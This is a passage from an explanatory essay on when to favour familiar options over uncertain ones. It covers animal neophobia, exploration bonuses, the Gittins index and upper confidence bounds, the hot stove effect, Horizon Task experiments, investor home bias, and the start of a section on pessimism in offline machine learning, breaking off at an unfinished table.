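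Some neophobia may not be an adaptation. Crane and Ferrari (2017), in *Patterns of predator neophobia*, combined studies from many kinds of animal and found that predation risk made animals more neophobic. Brain lesions did so more strongly, though the effect of a lesion is not a sensible response to danger. There is also little evidence that caution helps wild animals survive or breed. According to the introduction to *Repeatable aversion across threat types is linked with life-history traits*, few field studies connect neophobia with fitness, which makes the evidence from the released fish unusually valuable.

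Not every species is wary of novelty. In the crow study, New Caledonian crows on average approached their food sooner when a strange jelly lay beside it. However, only nine of them took part in that test, and they were the only birds in the study that had come straight from the wild. Greenberg and Mettke-Hofmann have argued that island birds should be especially drawn to novelty, because islands have fewer predators and more kinds of food available to each species. *Inference by Exclusion in Goffin Cockatoos (Cacatua goffini)* applies this idea to an island cockatoo, but the crow study found no general difference between island and mainland species.

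Some animals seek out novelty. This is easier to reconcile with the view that the right amount of caution depends on the stakes and on what an animal already knows than with the argument that animals avoid the new and that avoiding it must therefore be wise. An individual bird's caution can also change with its circumstances. Greenberg (1999), in *Relationships between juvenile object exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds*, notes that young songbirds often explore objects intensely while their parents still care for them, and become neophobic when they mature.

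## What an unfamiliar option can teach, and when to favour it

A young songbird has longer than an adult to use what it learns about a strange object, and its parents shield it from some of the harm if the object is dangerous. So curiosity may suit the young bird even if caution suits the adult. The same reasoning gives the strongest objection to a general preference for the familiar. The case for caution has so far mostly treated each choice as if it happened once. When a choice recurs, uncertainty about an option is a reason to try it, because the agent can choose a good option many times and drop a bad one after a single trial.

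### What one trial is worth

The value of information is how much learning something before a choice raises the average result of that choice. Suppose again that the bus is worth exactly 1 to the commuter, and that trams are worth 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. She has no leaflet about the new tram, but after one ride she will know exactly what it is worth.

She loses 1 point on average by taking the ride, because she gives up a bus worth 1 for a tram worth 0 on average. On later days she takes whichever line is better. The tram has a 31% chance of being better, and when it is, it beats the bus by 1.28 points on average. Otherwise she goes back to the bus and loses nothing more.

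average gain per later ride = 0.31 × 1.28 ≈ 0.40

Two later rides recover only about 0.8 of the point she gave up, and three recover about 1.2 points. She should therefore try the tram if she expects to make the trip at least three more times after the first ride.

The gain depends on how much trams vary. If their standard deviation were 1, the average gain would be only 0.08 per later ride, and she would need 13 later rides to justify the trial. If it were 4, the gain would be 1.15, and one later ride would be enough. More uncertainty makes the trial more attractive because she can keep the tram if it is good and leave it if it is bad. But the information is useful only if it could change her choice. Schmalensee's shopper, who already has a reliable brand, has nothing to gain from testing the other one.

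### How the caution margin changes with the future

The commuter usually has some evidence before her first ride. Suppose it is the earlier leaflet, with a noise variance of 16, for which she needed a caution margin of 4 when choosing only once.

Now suppose the leaflet's figure is 3 and she will make the trip once more afterwards. The estimate shrinks to 0.6, so trying the tram lowers her expected score on this ride by 0.4 points. The variance of her remaining uncertainty about the tram is 3.2, and by the same calculation as before, knowing its true value would gain her 0.53 points on the later ride. The expected gain exceeds the loss, so she should try the tram even though it falls well short of the margin. The table gives the thresholds when more trips remain, assuming that one ride reveals the tram's value and that she can always return to the bus.

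| Later rides | Try the tram if the leaflet's estimate exceeds | Best margin | Share of trams worth trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 13% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 49% |
| 10 | −3.4 | −4.4 | 78% |
| 100 | −10.4 | −11.4 | 99% |

With two later rides, the best rule is almost the same as the naive one. The naive rule tends to pick overrated trams, which lost her value when she chose only once, but here it leads her to try about the right number of them. With ten later rides, she should try a tram even if the leaflet makes it look 4 points worse than the bus. If she has years of travel ahead and still insists on a margin of 4, she will average about 1.13 on her later rides, compared with 1.40 if she tries the tram regardless of the leaflet.

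An ideal agent first shrinks her estimate of an uncertain option because the estimate is noisy, then adds an exploration bonus for the information she would gain by trying the option. The bonus depends on how far the option's true value might still lie from her corrected estimate and on how often she could use what she learned. Someone who relies on a single margin has to combine both adjustments in one number, which can be positive or negative.

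Repetition also reverses the usual preference between Ellsberg's urns. Suppose the unknown urn holds either 30 or 70 red balls out of 100, with equal probability, and someone bets on it many times, seeing each ball before putting it back. She has a 50% chance of winning her first bet. If the first ball is red, the chance that the urn holds 70 red balls rises to 0.7, and the chance that the next ball is red is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. As she learns more, she will win close to 70% of her bets, whereas she can expect to win only half of her bets on the 50:50 urn.

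This is a difficulty for the theory that people avoid the unknown urn in the laboratory out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere. Many choices outside the laboratory repeat, and in those a good habit would favour the option with unknown odds. The theory can hold only if the habit formed in other situations, such as choices that teach little, choices that nobody can undo, or dealings with people who may have fixed the odds.

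### The Gittins index

Problems of this kind are called bandit problems, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines must decide how long to test each one. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found an exact solution for a large class of them. It gives each option a score, now called its Gittins index, and the best policy is always to take the option with the highest score.

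The index answers a question about one option at a time. How good would a perfectly known alternative have to be before the agent was indifferent between taking it for ever and trying the uncertain option with the right to switch back? In general,

Gittins index = highest value, over all rules for when to stop, of (expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of rounds before stopping)

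Discounting means that each round counts for a fraction δ of the round before it. For the commuter, δ can be the chance that she will still be living here for another ride. A bus worth c brings her c / (1 − δ) in total. If she tries the tram first, she gets 0 on average now, and from the next ride on she gets the better of the two lines. Setting the two totals equal gives

c = δ × average value of the better of the tram and c

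The solution is 0.55 if δ is 0.5, 1.80 if δ is 0.9, and 3.44 if δ is 0.99. These values of δ correspond to an average of 1, 9 and 99 later rides. Her bus is worth 1, so she should stay on it in the first case and try the tram in the other two. Because the tram's average value is 0, the whole index is an exploration bonus.

The solution applies only if the agent takes one option at a time, options do not change while she ignores them, trying one teaches her nothing about the others, and δ stays constant. Choosing the option with the highest index is not always best if there is a fixed last round or if switching carries a penalty. Even when these conditions hold, the index can be hard to calculate, and it requires a prior, which the commuter may not have.

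### Upper confidence bounds

A simpler rule needs no prior. Lai and Robbins studied how much an agent loses in total, compared with always taking the best option, because she has to find out which one it is. They proved in 1985 that, for any rule that does well across all problems of a given type, this loss must eventually grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. They also showed how to achieve that rate. It is very slow, because going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm.

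In 2002 Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published a version that is easy to compute. For rewards between 0 and 1, the agent always takes the option with the highest

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of rounds so far and n is the number of times she has taken that option. The score is an upper confidence bound, a value that the option's true average is unlikely to exceed.

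Suppose the commuter scores each trip 1 if she arrives on time and 0 if she doesn't. In 1,000 trips she has taken the bus 900 times and been on time for 60% of them, and she has taken the tram 100 times and been on time for 40%. The bus scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and the tram 0.40 + 0.37 = 0.77, so the rule sends her back to the tram. If it goes on being punctual 40% of the time, its score falls below the bus's after about 33 more rides. (Most commuters would have given up on the tram long before. The rule makes no use of anything they know about transit lines, and it is designed for very long runs of choices.)

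Each ride reduces the tram's bonus, so the tram's score cannot stay too high for long. While she leaves the tram untried, its score slowly climbs as t grows, which keeps it in consideration. If she subtracted the bonus instead of adding it, the tram would start with a huge penalty, so she would never ride it and the penalty would never shrink. Subtracting makes more sense when no new evidence can arrive, as in machine learning from a fixed dataset.

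### The hot stove effect

A commuter who is too optimistic about the tram will ride it and find out, but one who is too pessimistic will stay on the bus and keep her mistaken belief. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used this asymmetry to offer a new explanation of why individuals and organisations seem risk averse and resistant to change, which other accounts put down to character or culture. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards will not sit on a cold one either.

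The commuter can come to underrate the tram without giving it up completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that trying it less often after a bad start is enough. In his example, a learner samples an option whose results have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She takes two samples, then ten more if those two average above zero, or one more if they don't. Her final estimate is the average of all her samples. Across many such learners, the final estimates average −0.14, and nearly three in five are negative.

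For example, one learner's first two samples might average 1 and another's −1. The first learner takes ten more samples, which dilute her good start, so her final estimate will be about 2/12, or 0.17. The second takes only one more, so hers will be about −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally common, but the bad ones are diluted less.

The error grows with the option's variability. If the standard deviation is 5, the average estimate is −0.71. Someone who samples two equally good lines this way, one steady and one erratic, will on average rate the erratic one more than half a point lower. So she may avoid it and look risk averse, although she cares only about averages. But the direction of the error depends on how she samples. A transit inspector who spends more time on the lines that start badly will overrate lines on average.

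Denrell relates the effect to several observations. People underestimate how trustworthy others are, which Fetchenhauer and Dunning traced to lopsided feedback. People discover their mistake when they trust a cheat, but not when they refuse to deal with an honest stranger. Similarly, if customers avoid products with poor early online reviews, few will write the later reviews that might correct the average.

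The hot stove effect biases estimates in the opposite direction from the optimizer's curse, though both arise from errors that are unbiased to begin with. An agent tends to overestimate the option she picks, but she corrects that error by using it. Once she drops an option, she tends to underestimate it, and she is no longer collecting the evidence that would correct her. A commuter who thinks poorly of trams because she tried a few and gave up is probably underrating them already, and an extra caution margin would make that error larger.

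This also limits how well she can learn the right margin from experience. If she sets the margin so high that no tram clears it, she gets no evidence that it is too high.

Shrinking the low estimates removes only part of the problem. Denrell shows that learners who know the prior and use Bayes' rule are right on average, even when they sample less after a bad start. Yet most of them still end up with estimates below the prior mean. With the sampling rule above, 53% do so if a single result has the same variance as the options' true values, and 58% if its variance is five times as large. Learners with low estimates have seen fewer results and their estimates are closer to the prior mean, so a minority with very favourable estimates balances them.

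Lasting pessimism can also be reasonable. The commuter could discover that an abandoned tram is good only by riding it more, and because it is probably a poor tram, at some point this is no longer worthwhile. Even an agent who follows the Gittins index will sometimes abandon the best option permanently after a run of bad luck.

### What people do when more choices remain

If people value information, they should choose an unfamiliar option more often when they have more chances to use what they learn. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, tested this with what later researchers call the Horizon Task. Participants play many short games with two slot machines, one of which pays more on average. In each game, the experimenter dictates the first four plays, either three on one machine and one on the other or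 two on each. The participant then gets either one free choice or six.

The analysis compares the first free choice in the two kinds of game. With one choice left, information is useless, so any preference for or against the less-played machine reflects the participant's ordinary attitude to uncertainty. If she picks that machine more often when five more choices follow, the increase measures how much she values information. Because each participant is compared with herself, a general dislike of ambiguity cancels out.

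Wilson and colleagues concluded that people explore in two ways: they lean towards the option that will teach them more (directed exploration), and their choices become more variable (random exploration). *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* describes directed exploration as a shift in the indifference point, the gap in observed payouts at which people are equally likely to choose either machine. The indifference point directly measures the caution margin, and it moves in favour of the less-known machine when more choices remain.

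Recent experiments have repeated both findings. Wang and Wilson (2026) tested 65 people in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*. *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice* reports two samples, of 150 and 100 people. The table gives the average change between short and long games divided by the standard deviation of that change across people, calculated from the published test statistics.

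| Sample | People | More directed exploration | More random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wilson | 65 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, first | 150 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, second | 100 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

If the changes are normally distributed, an effect of 0.8 means that about four people in five shifted towards the less-known machine. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* reports a similarly strong pattern in a related game, where people with a long horizon picked the option with the best record less often and options they had seen little of more often. The effect sizes were about 0.80 on a scale that cannot exceed 1. In *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours*, participants also chose a completely new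 option more often when the horizon was long.

Random exploration matters to the error-correction defence because it makes noise useful. Someone whose judgments vary will sometimes choose an option that a more consistent person would ignore, and in a long game she may learn something from it. To measure how much of this variability is random, Wang and Wilson had participants play the same game twice without telling them. They estimated that at least 14% of the variability came from a repeatable response to what was on the screen, so up to 86% may be random.

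These experiments show that people adjust in the right direction, but not that they adjust by the right amount. In theory, people with eleven choices left should explore more than people with six. Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, found that participants took the machine with the lower expected payout on 33% of first free choices with one choice left, 39% with six and 38% with eleven. With only 22 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a small difference. The theory also predicts that impatient people explore less, since they care less about later choices. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports a link between the two traits.

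The most awkward result comes from *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025), which tested 236 people on three exploration games and retested 175 of them six weeks later. In the Horizon Task, people favoured the less-known machine more when the game was long, in both sessions. In another game, they chose 200 times among four options whose payouts kept drifting. Exploring should be valuable in such a game because old knowledge becomes outdated, yet participants avoided the options they were unsure of. The estimated bonus for uncertainty was −0.41 in the first session (plausible range −0.62 to −0.21) and −0.47 in the second.

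Part of this may be an artefact. Warren and colleagues point out that in an earlier study with the same kind of game, the options people knew least about also tended to give low rewards. Researchers fitting a model to such choices can mistake avoidance of poor options for avoidance of uncertain ones. The dictated plays in the Horizon Task prevent this confusion. But people may also be less willing to explore when, unlike in that task, they aren't told how many choices remain and the comparison isn't made so plain.

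Individual differences in exploration are hard to measure. Witte and colleagues found that people's directed exploration scores in the Horizon Task only weakly predicted their scores six weeks later (a reliability of 0.30, where 1 would be perfect), and scores from different games correlated at only 0.12 to 0.39. So although the effect of the horizon is well established for groups, it would be risky to label a particular person an explorer. Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues review evidence that many organisms use both directed and random exploration.

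### When to add a bonus and when to demand a margin

Uncertainty about an option can call for a bonus or a margin, depending on the situation. Repetition matters most in the commuter's case, specifically how often she can use what she learns, which may be less often than she makes the choice. Someone who moves house every ten years may find that what they learned about one neighbourhood is out of date by the next move.

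Repetition helps only if the agent can go back. The commuter's gain of 0.40 per later ride depends on her returning to the bus after a bad ride. If she had to stay with the tram after trying it, she would lose an average of 1 point per ride, and a longer future would increase the total loss. Some trials are irreversible because they can end all future choices. Suppose an animal's familiar food is worth 10 points a meal, and a new food would be worth 11, except for a 10% chance that the first bite kills. For each later meal, trying the new food gains an average of 0.9 points from the better food and loses an average of 1 from the risk of death, so the animal should refuse however long it might live. If it can nibble a harmless amount first, it gets the information without the risk, and a long future is again a reason to try.

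The quality of the feedback matters too. Suppose the tram service varies so much from day to day that the commuter learns no more from one ride than she did from a leaflet. A single trial then gains her only 0.06 points per later ride, so she needs 17 later rides to make up for the point she gave up. If she never finds out how good her choice was, as often happens to donors, she learns nothing from trying the option and should judge it as if she were choosing once.

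Finally, the person who tries an unfamiliar option may not be the one who benefits. A visitor who leaves town tomorrow loses 1 point on average by trying the tram instead of the bus, and has no later rides. If three colleagues share her tastes, will hear her report and have one ride left each, they gain about 1.2 points between them. The group does better if she tries the tram, although she would do better on the bus. When everyone in a group reasons this way, each waits for someone else to go first, as birds in flocks may do beside a strange object.

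The opposite problem arises when one person learns from the unfamiliar option and another takes the risk. A surgeon practising a new technique will use what she learns for the rest of her career, while her first patients face the added risk of her inexperience. Each patient has the operation once and may be unable to reverse it. Such a patient should therefore use the margin for a single choice, even if the surgeon, counting all her future operations, would be right to add a bonus for what she will learn.

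## Home bias in investment as a test

Many investors hold far more domestic or local shares than a diversified portfolio would contain, a pattern economists call home bias. They do this even though, unlike a patient who must accept or refuse an operation, they can buy shares in both familiar and unfamiliar companies. Because share returns are on record, researchers can use home bias to test the defence of familiar options in decisions where people's own savings are at stake.

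### Why home bias is a puzzle

National stock markets do not always rise and fall together, so owning several is less risky than owning one. Suppose a home market and a foreign one each return 6% a year more than a safe deposit on average, with a standard deviation of 14% and a correlation of 0.5 (1 would mean that they always move together, and 0 that they are unrelated). An investor who splits her money equally between them expects the same average return, but its standard deviation falls to about 12%. If nobody can tell which shares will do better, under standard theory she should hold each market in proportion to its size.

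French and Poterba (1991), in *Investor Diversification and International Equity Markets*, estimated how far investors were from doing this at the end of 1989. The table adds Australian figures from Conversable Economist's *The Home Bias Puzzle* (2013). Its last column uses a common measure:

home bias = 1 − (foreign share of the portfolio / foreign share of the world market)

An investor who follows the theory scores 0, and one who owns nothing abroad scores 1.

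| Investors | Home market as a share of world value | Share of their equities held at home | Home bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1989 | 48% | 93.8% | 0.88 |
| Japan, 1989 | 27% | 98.1% | 0.97 |
| United Kingdom, 1989 | 14% | 82.0% | 0.79 |
| Australia, published 2013 | 1.8% | 76.1% | 0.76 |

(For 1989, "world" means the six largest markets.)

Home bias has since fallen in most places. Rao and Harris (2021), in *Did Home Bias Help?*, cite data showing that pension schemes cut the domestic share of their equities from an average of 67% in 2000 to 38.5% in 2020. Drew (2025), in *Equity Home Bias in Space and Time*, measured 43 countries over the same two decades and found negligible bias in developed Europe but persistently high bias in Asia's emerging markets. In the 15 largest markets in 2020, domestic holdings were between 1.7 and 90 times what theory recommends. This ratio makes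 small countries look more biased. For example, the Australian figures above give a ratio of 42, and the American figures give 2. MSCI's *Five Takeaways for Country Investing from 2025's Historic Equity Shift* (2025) examined about $10 trillion in exchange-traded funds and found that investors in several countries still overweight their home market.

French and Poterba asked what investors would have to believe for the 1989 holdings to be their best choice. Someone who weighs average return against variance should hold a portfolio only if, for every market in it,

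expected return = risk aversion × covariance of the market with her portfolio

They set risk aversion at 3. In the two-market example, an investor with everything at home would then have to expect returns of 5.9% at home and 2.9% abroad. In the real data, Americans had to expect 2.5 points more from their own market than from Japan's, the Japanese 3.5 points more from theirs than from America's, and the British over 5 points more from theirs than from America's. Compared with the beliefs of an investor who held every market in proportion to its size, Americans needed only 0.9 points of extra optimism about their own market, because it was so large.

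People's forecasts only partly matched these implied beliefs. In a survey from early 1990 that French and Poterba cite, American portfolio managers expected returns of −0.3% from the Dow and −9.1% from the Nikkei, while Japanese managers expected 12.6% and 10.8%. The Japanese managers were more optimistic about the Nikkei than the Americans were, but they still expected the Dow to do better, which doesn't fit well with Japanese investors keeping 98% of their equity at home. Legal and practical barriers don't explain the home bias either. French and Poterba point out that most investors could credit foreign dividend taxes against their own taxes and that holdings were well below the legal limits. They also note that Americans' gross purchases of foreign shares were fifty times their net purchases, so trading abroad was cheap enough to do often.

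### Do familiar shares earn more?

If investors favour familiar assets because they can judge them more accurately, their familiar holdings should earn more than their unfamiliar ones. If familiarity only makes an asset feel safer, both kinds of holding should earn about the same, and investors take on extra risk without a higher return.

Researchers usually run this test inside one country, comparing shares of nearby companies with shares of distant ones, so that currencies and foreign taxes don't interfere. Coval and Moskowitz (2001), in *The Geography of Investment*, followed the quarterly holdings of actively managed American funds from 1975 to 1994 and found that managers earned substantial abnormal returns on nearby companies. According to Chicago Booth's *A Local Information Advantage*, the average manager's holdings within about sixty miles of the office earned 2.67% a year more than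 distant ones.

Comparing the local shares that managers held with the local shares they avoided gives better evidence of judgment. The shares they held did better by about 3% a year after adjusting for risk. Feeling comfortable with local companies would not by itself help a manager tell the good ones from the bad. The gains were largest for small, old funds that held few stocks and were based in remote places, and absent for large, young funds in big cities. Moskowitz suspects that the effect comes from a few managers who belong to the same clubs as the local chief executives.

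Households are more relevant to the defence than professionals, but the evidence on them is disputed. Ivkovich and Weisbenner (2003), in *Local Does as Local Is*, used the records of 78,000 households at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996 and counted a company as local if its headquarters was within 250 miles of the household. About 31% of the average household's shares were local, nearly 20 percentage points more than the locations of American companies would predict, although more than half of the households owned no local company. Local holdings earned 3.7% a year more than distant ones, or 3.2% in the journal version (Ivković and Weisbenner, 2005). The gain was larger for companies outside the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and there was none for companies in it. This fits an information advantage, because outsiders have less information about smaller companies.

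Seasholes and Zhu (2010), in *Individual Investors and Local Bias*, used data from the same broker and found no advantage in local holdings. Their method differed mainly in pooling everyone's local shares into one portfolio and tracking its return over time. Suppose 500 people near a factory own its shares, and the shares do well for a reason none of them foresaw. Averaging household by household can count this one piece of luck as 500 successes, whereas in the pooled portfolio it counts once. After removing the part of the return explained by ordinary exposure to market risk, they found no excess return. A university summary, HKUST's *Individual Investors and Local Bias* (2011), reports that the local holdings of 43,132 households beat the market by an insignificant 0.8% a year.

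The two teams' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Ivkovich and Weisbenner also pooled their households, and the local portfolio then beat the distant one by 0.12% a month after adjusting for risk, or about 1.4% a year. The remaining disagreement is mostly about smaller companies, where Ivkovich and Weisbenner found a local advantage of 0.26% a month.

Seasholes and Zhu also looked at trades, which should show information more clearly than holdings do, since someone who learns something valuable will act on it. The local shares that households bought later underperformed the local shares they sold by 1.7% a year, and by 2.3% among smaller companies. Their follow-up, *Investing in What You Know*, covered 950,000 trades and found that the same gap was wider for remote shares.

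That last result suggests that households make worse mistakes with companies they know less about, as the error-correction defence assumes. But they also lost by trading the companies they knew. Seasholes and Zhu recommend an index fund, which buys every share in a market and requires no judgment about any of them. An investor who finds her own estimates unreliable can therefore do better with an index fund than with familiar shares.

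A positive result in this test would not be conclusive either, because, as *Information Environment and the Geography of Firms and Investors* points out, limited attention also predicts higher returns on locally owned companies. If only people nearby have heard of a company, they bear all its risk, and its price must be low enough to compensate them. They then earn higher returns without having judged the company any better. Branikas, Hong and Xu (2017), in *Location Choice, Portfolio Choice*, add that households choose where to live, and whatever draws someone to a city may also draw her to its companies. When they adjusted for this, both the local bias and the performance of local picks shrank significantly.

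Any advantage local investors had may also be mostly gone. Bernile, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Has local informational advantage disappeared?*, found that local investors' long-term advantage vanished around 2000 and that institutions' local bias declined with it, though institutions' local trades still did better than their other trades in the short term. Two recent research summaries describe advantages that may remain, but few people saving for retirement can use them. Basilico (2026), in *Face-to-Face Social Interactions and Local Informational Advantage*, reports on a paper that used the COVID lockdowns to argue that fund managers get their edge from meeting people in person. Klement on Investing's *Technology does not make squirrels less important* describes evidence that local investors digest company news an hour or two before others and make a tiny profit from it.

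### Telephone companies and employers

In some cases the investor has no plausible information advantage and favours the familiar company anyway. After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, seven regional companies provided most of America's local telephone service. All seven were large, traded in New York and equally easy to buy. Huberman (2001), in *Familiarity Breeds Investment*, compared the number of shareholders each company had in each state at the end of 1996. In 47 of 48 places (states plus Washington, D.C.), more people held shares in the local company than in any of the other six. Montana was the exception. The average account was also larger for the local company, at $13,817 compared with $8,869 for the others.

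Huberman did not measure returns, but he had other reasons to doubt that these people were using information. A customer's job and house already depend on her region's economy, so she should hold less of the local company than of the other six. Baxter and Jermann made the same argument about countries in 1997 and calculated that a typical investor should bet against her own national market because her wages already rise and fall with it. Huberman also argued that a well-informed person should find as many reasons to sell as to buy, but in every state the local telephone company was at least as popular as the average of the others, and its owners seemed to buy and hold.

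Studies of beliefs support the same conclusion. Huberman cites an experiment by Kilka and Weber in which American and German business students forecast the returns of individual shares from both countries. The students gave narrower ranges and expected higher returns for the companies they felt competent to judge. Better knowledge alone would explain the narrower ranges but not the higher expected returns.

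Home bias is strongest among employees who invest in their own company. Huberman reports that company stock made up about a third of the assets in large American retirement plans, and that employees put 20–30% of the money they could freely allocate into it. At J.P. Morgan, where people presumably understood diversification, the figure was 19%, even though employees had no incentive to choose the stock. In a survey of 803 participants in such plans, respondents rated their employer's stock as safer than a diversified fund of domestic shares. Ivkovich and Weisbenner cite a study by Benartzi, who found that the share of a plan that employees put into company stock did not predict how the stock would do, which suggests that they were not acting on better information than outsiders had.

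Norwegian data extend this to whole industries. *Do Individual Investors Have Asymmetric Information Based on Work Experience?*, by Døskeland and Hvide, uses ten years of transactions by every individual investor in the country. Excluding stock in their own employers, investors held 11% of their portfolios in the industry they worked in. These holdings did not earn the high returns expected from inside knowledge, and they tend to fall in value when the investor's job is at risk.

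### Learning more about what one already knows

A model by Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2009) reveals a gap in Huberman's argument about buying and selling. The investor in the model starts with slightly better information about home assets and can do a limited amount of research before she invests. She studies home assets, which increases her information advantage, even though she could reduce it by studying foreign assets.

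A simplified version shows why. Suppose home and foreign returns are unrelated and the investor expects the same average return from both, but she is a little less uncertain about home, with a standard deviation of 19% against 20%. A risk-averse investor holds each asset in proportion to its expected return divided by its variance, so she starts with 53% of her portfolio at home. She can do enough research to halve the variance of one market or to cut both variances by about 30%.

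The investor does worst if she splits her research between home and foreign shares. Research is more useful when more money depends on it, and she invests more where she has done the research. Researching only home shares is slightly better than researching only foreign ones, because she starts out knowing more about home shares. After halving the home variance, she holds 69% at home on average. She will sometimes learn bad news and sell, as Huberman says a well-informed person should, but on average she owns more home shares because they have become less risky for her.

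In the full model, prices strengthen the effect. Prices already reflect widely known information, so an investor profits most from knowing what others don't. Investors abroad study their own markets, which gives investors at home more reason to study theirs.

This is a coherent reason for a reasonable person to favour what she knows. It fits the fund managers in small towns fairly well but fits employees badly. The model predicts that people who concentrate on familiar shares will earn more on them and will trade when they learn something, but most holders of company stock appear to do neither.

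### Marking down what one cannot describe

Ambiguity-based models can explain concentration without an information advantage. Uppal and Wang (2003) and Boyle, Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2012) describe an investor who applies something like the maxmin rule to each asset's average return. She acts on an estimate at the low end of what she finds plausible. She lowers her estimates less for familiar assets, so she concentrates her portfolio in them.

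The effect is large because markets are correlated. When two markets are equally volatile, the best holdings are in these proportions:

home : foreign = (home return − correlation × foreign return) : (foreign return − correlation × home return)

The two markets described at the start each have an expected return of 6%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the investor lowers the estimated return only for the foreign market.

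| Markdown of the foreign return | Return she acts on | Share held at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6% | 50% |
| 1 point | 5% | 64% |
| 2 points | 4% | 80% |
| 3 points | 3% | 100% |

If she marks both markets down by the same amount, she returns to an even split. This matches Boyle and colleagues' result that an investor who is equally unsure of everything should diversify fully. Uppal and Wang found that small differences in familiarity matter more when the investor distrusts her whole picture of the market. In the example, if she takes 3 points off both markets and 1 further point off the foreign one, her home share rises from 64% to 80%. Her home share is also higher when the two markets are more correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the 1-point markdown on the foreign market gives a home share of 91%. This makes some sense, since a foreign market that moves almost exactly like her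 own offers little protection to make up for her doubt about it.

These models predict that familiar holdings earn no more than unfamiliar ones, which is close to what Seasholes and Zhu found. But the models describe the investor's attitude without showing that it benefits her. Her best guess of 6% for the foreign market may be right on average. If so, and she keeps all her money at home because she marks that guess down by 3 points, she takes more risk for the same return. With a risk aversion of 3, that is as bad as losing 0.7% of her wealth every year. The markdown would correct her estimates only if foreign returns tended to fall short of them.

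### What estimation error does justify

Estimates of average returns are poor. French and Poterba report that even 60 years of American data leave a standard error of 2 percentage points in the average annual return, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere in a range 8 points wide. Halving the error would take 240 years of data. An investor who believes that her own market will beat another by 2 points can therefore go on believing it for a lifetime. Past returns give her little guidance, because the market where investors gained most by staying at home has changed several times. According to MSCI (2025), Japan led in the 1970s and 1980s and Europe followed.

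Anyone who feeds such estimates into a formula for the best holdings will run into the optimizer's curse. Suppose both markets truly return 6%, but the estimates are 8% for one and 4% for the other, each off by one standard error. The formula puts everything into the first market. Equal weights, which ignore the estimates, would be exactly right here. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) calculated that, with 25 assets that behave like American shares, an investor would need about 3,000 months of data before optimised weights could be expected to beat equal ones.

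Shrinkage works differently for the investor than it did for the commuter, whose bus was better than the average tram. Stock prices already reflect many people's estimates, so a company the investor knows nothing about is on average no worse a purchase than one she knows well. When she shrinks a noisy estimate of a foreign market's return, it ends up near the average return of all markets, which gives her a reason to spread her money across them.

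Shrinkage leaves some uncertainty about the average return, and a risk-averse investor should count that as risk. Suppose she has 60 years of data on her home market and 15 on the foreign one, giving standard errors of 2 and 4 percentage points. If she invests for one year, this difference is small compared with ordinary market swings, and her best home share is 53%. If she must fix her portfolio for 20 years, an error in the average accumulates every year, and her best home share is about 70%. Estimation error therefore supports a moderate preference for home, but one much weaker than Japanese or American investors showed in 1989. A Brazilian case study by the CFA Institute likewise favoured a modest home allocation over a purely domestic portfolio.

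*Portfolio Concentration and the Performance of Individual Investors* suggests that returns might fall as an investor adds shares, because she may have good information about only a few companies and can watch only a few closely. Such an investor can put part of her money into those companies and the rest into an index fund. How much she should put into the companies depends on how much more she earns on them. Suppose a single share's returns have a standard deviation of 40% and the market component has a standard deviation of 20%, which leaves a company-specific variance of 0.12. With a risk aversion of 3, the results are as follows.

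| Share of savings in one company, rest in an index fund | Loss from extra risk, as a sure yearly amount | Extra return the company must earn to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 15% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| 90% | 14.6% | 16.2% |

The loss from the extra risk of holding one company grows with the square of the share of savings put into it. Ivković and Weisbenner measured a gap of 3.2% a year between local and distant shares. Even if a household could beat an index fund by that much with one local company, it would do best to put about 9% of its savings there, and above about 18% it would be worse off than with the fund alone. The average household in their data held three companies in its brokerage account. If those were all its savings, divided equally, the extra risk would be as bad as losing 6% a year, though many of these households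 presumably had other savings.

Company stock in a retirement plan is the extreme case of home bias. Huberman reports that the plan at Abbott Laboratories was 90% in Abbott shares even after employees gained other choices. At Mercury Finance, where participants chose how to divide their own contributions, nearly two thirds of the plan was in the company's stock at the end of 1994. Mercury's share price fell from $12.25 to $2.25 in the first months of 1997. The table does not show that these participants also depended on Mercury for their wages.

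## Penalties for uncertainty in machine learning

A program that learns from a fixed record of past decisions cannot correct its estimates by trying actions and observing the results. If it overrates an action that the record barely covers, it will keep choosing that action, and nobody will discover the mistake until the program is in use. Many machine-learning researchers therefore rank options by their estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty, an approach they call pessimism.

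### Sixty out of a hundred or three out of four

Suppose an engineer is building a program that will choose between actions A and B. She can't run new trials, which is often true in medicine or driving because experiments can be dangerous. In her log, A succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and B in 3 of 4. The standard error of a success rate p over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.05 for A and 0.22 for B.

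| How she scores the actions | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
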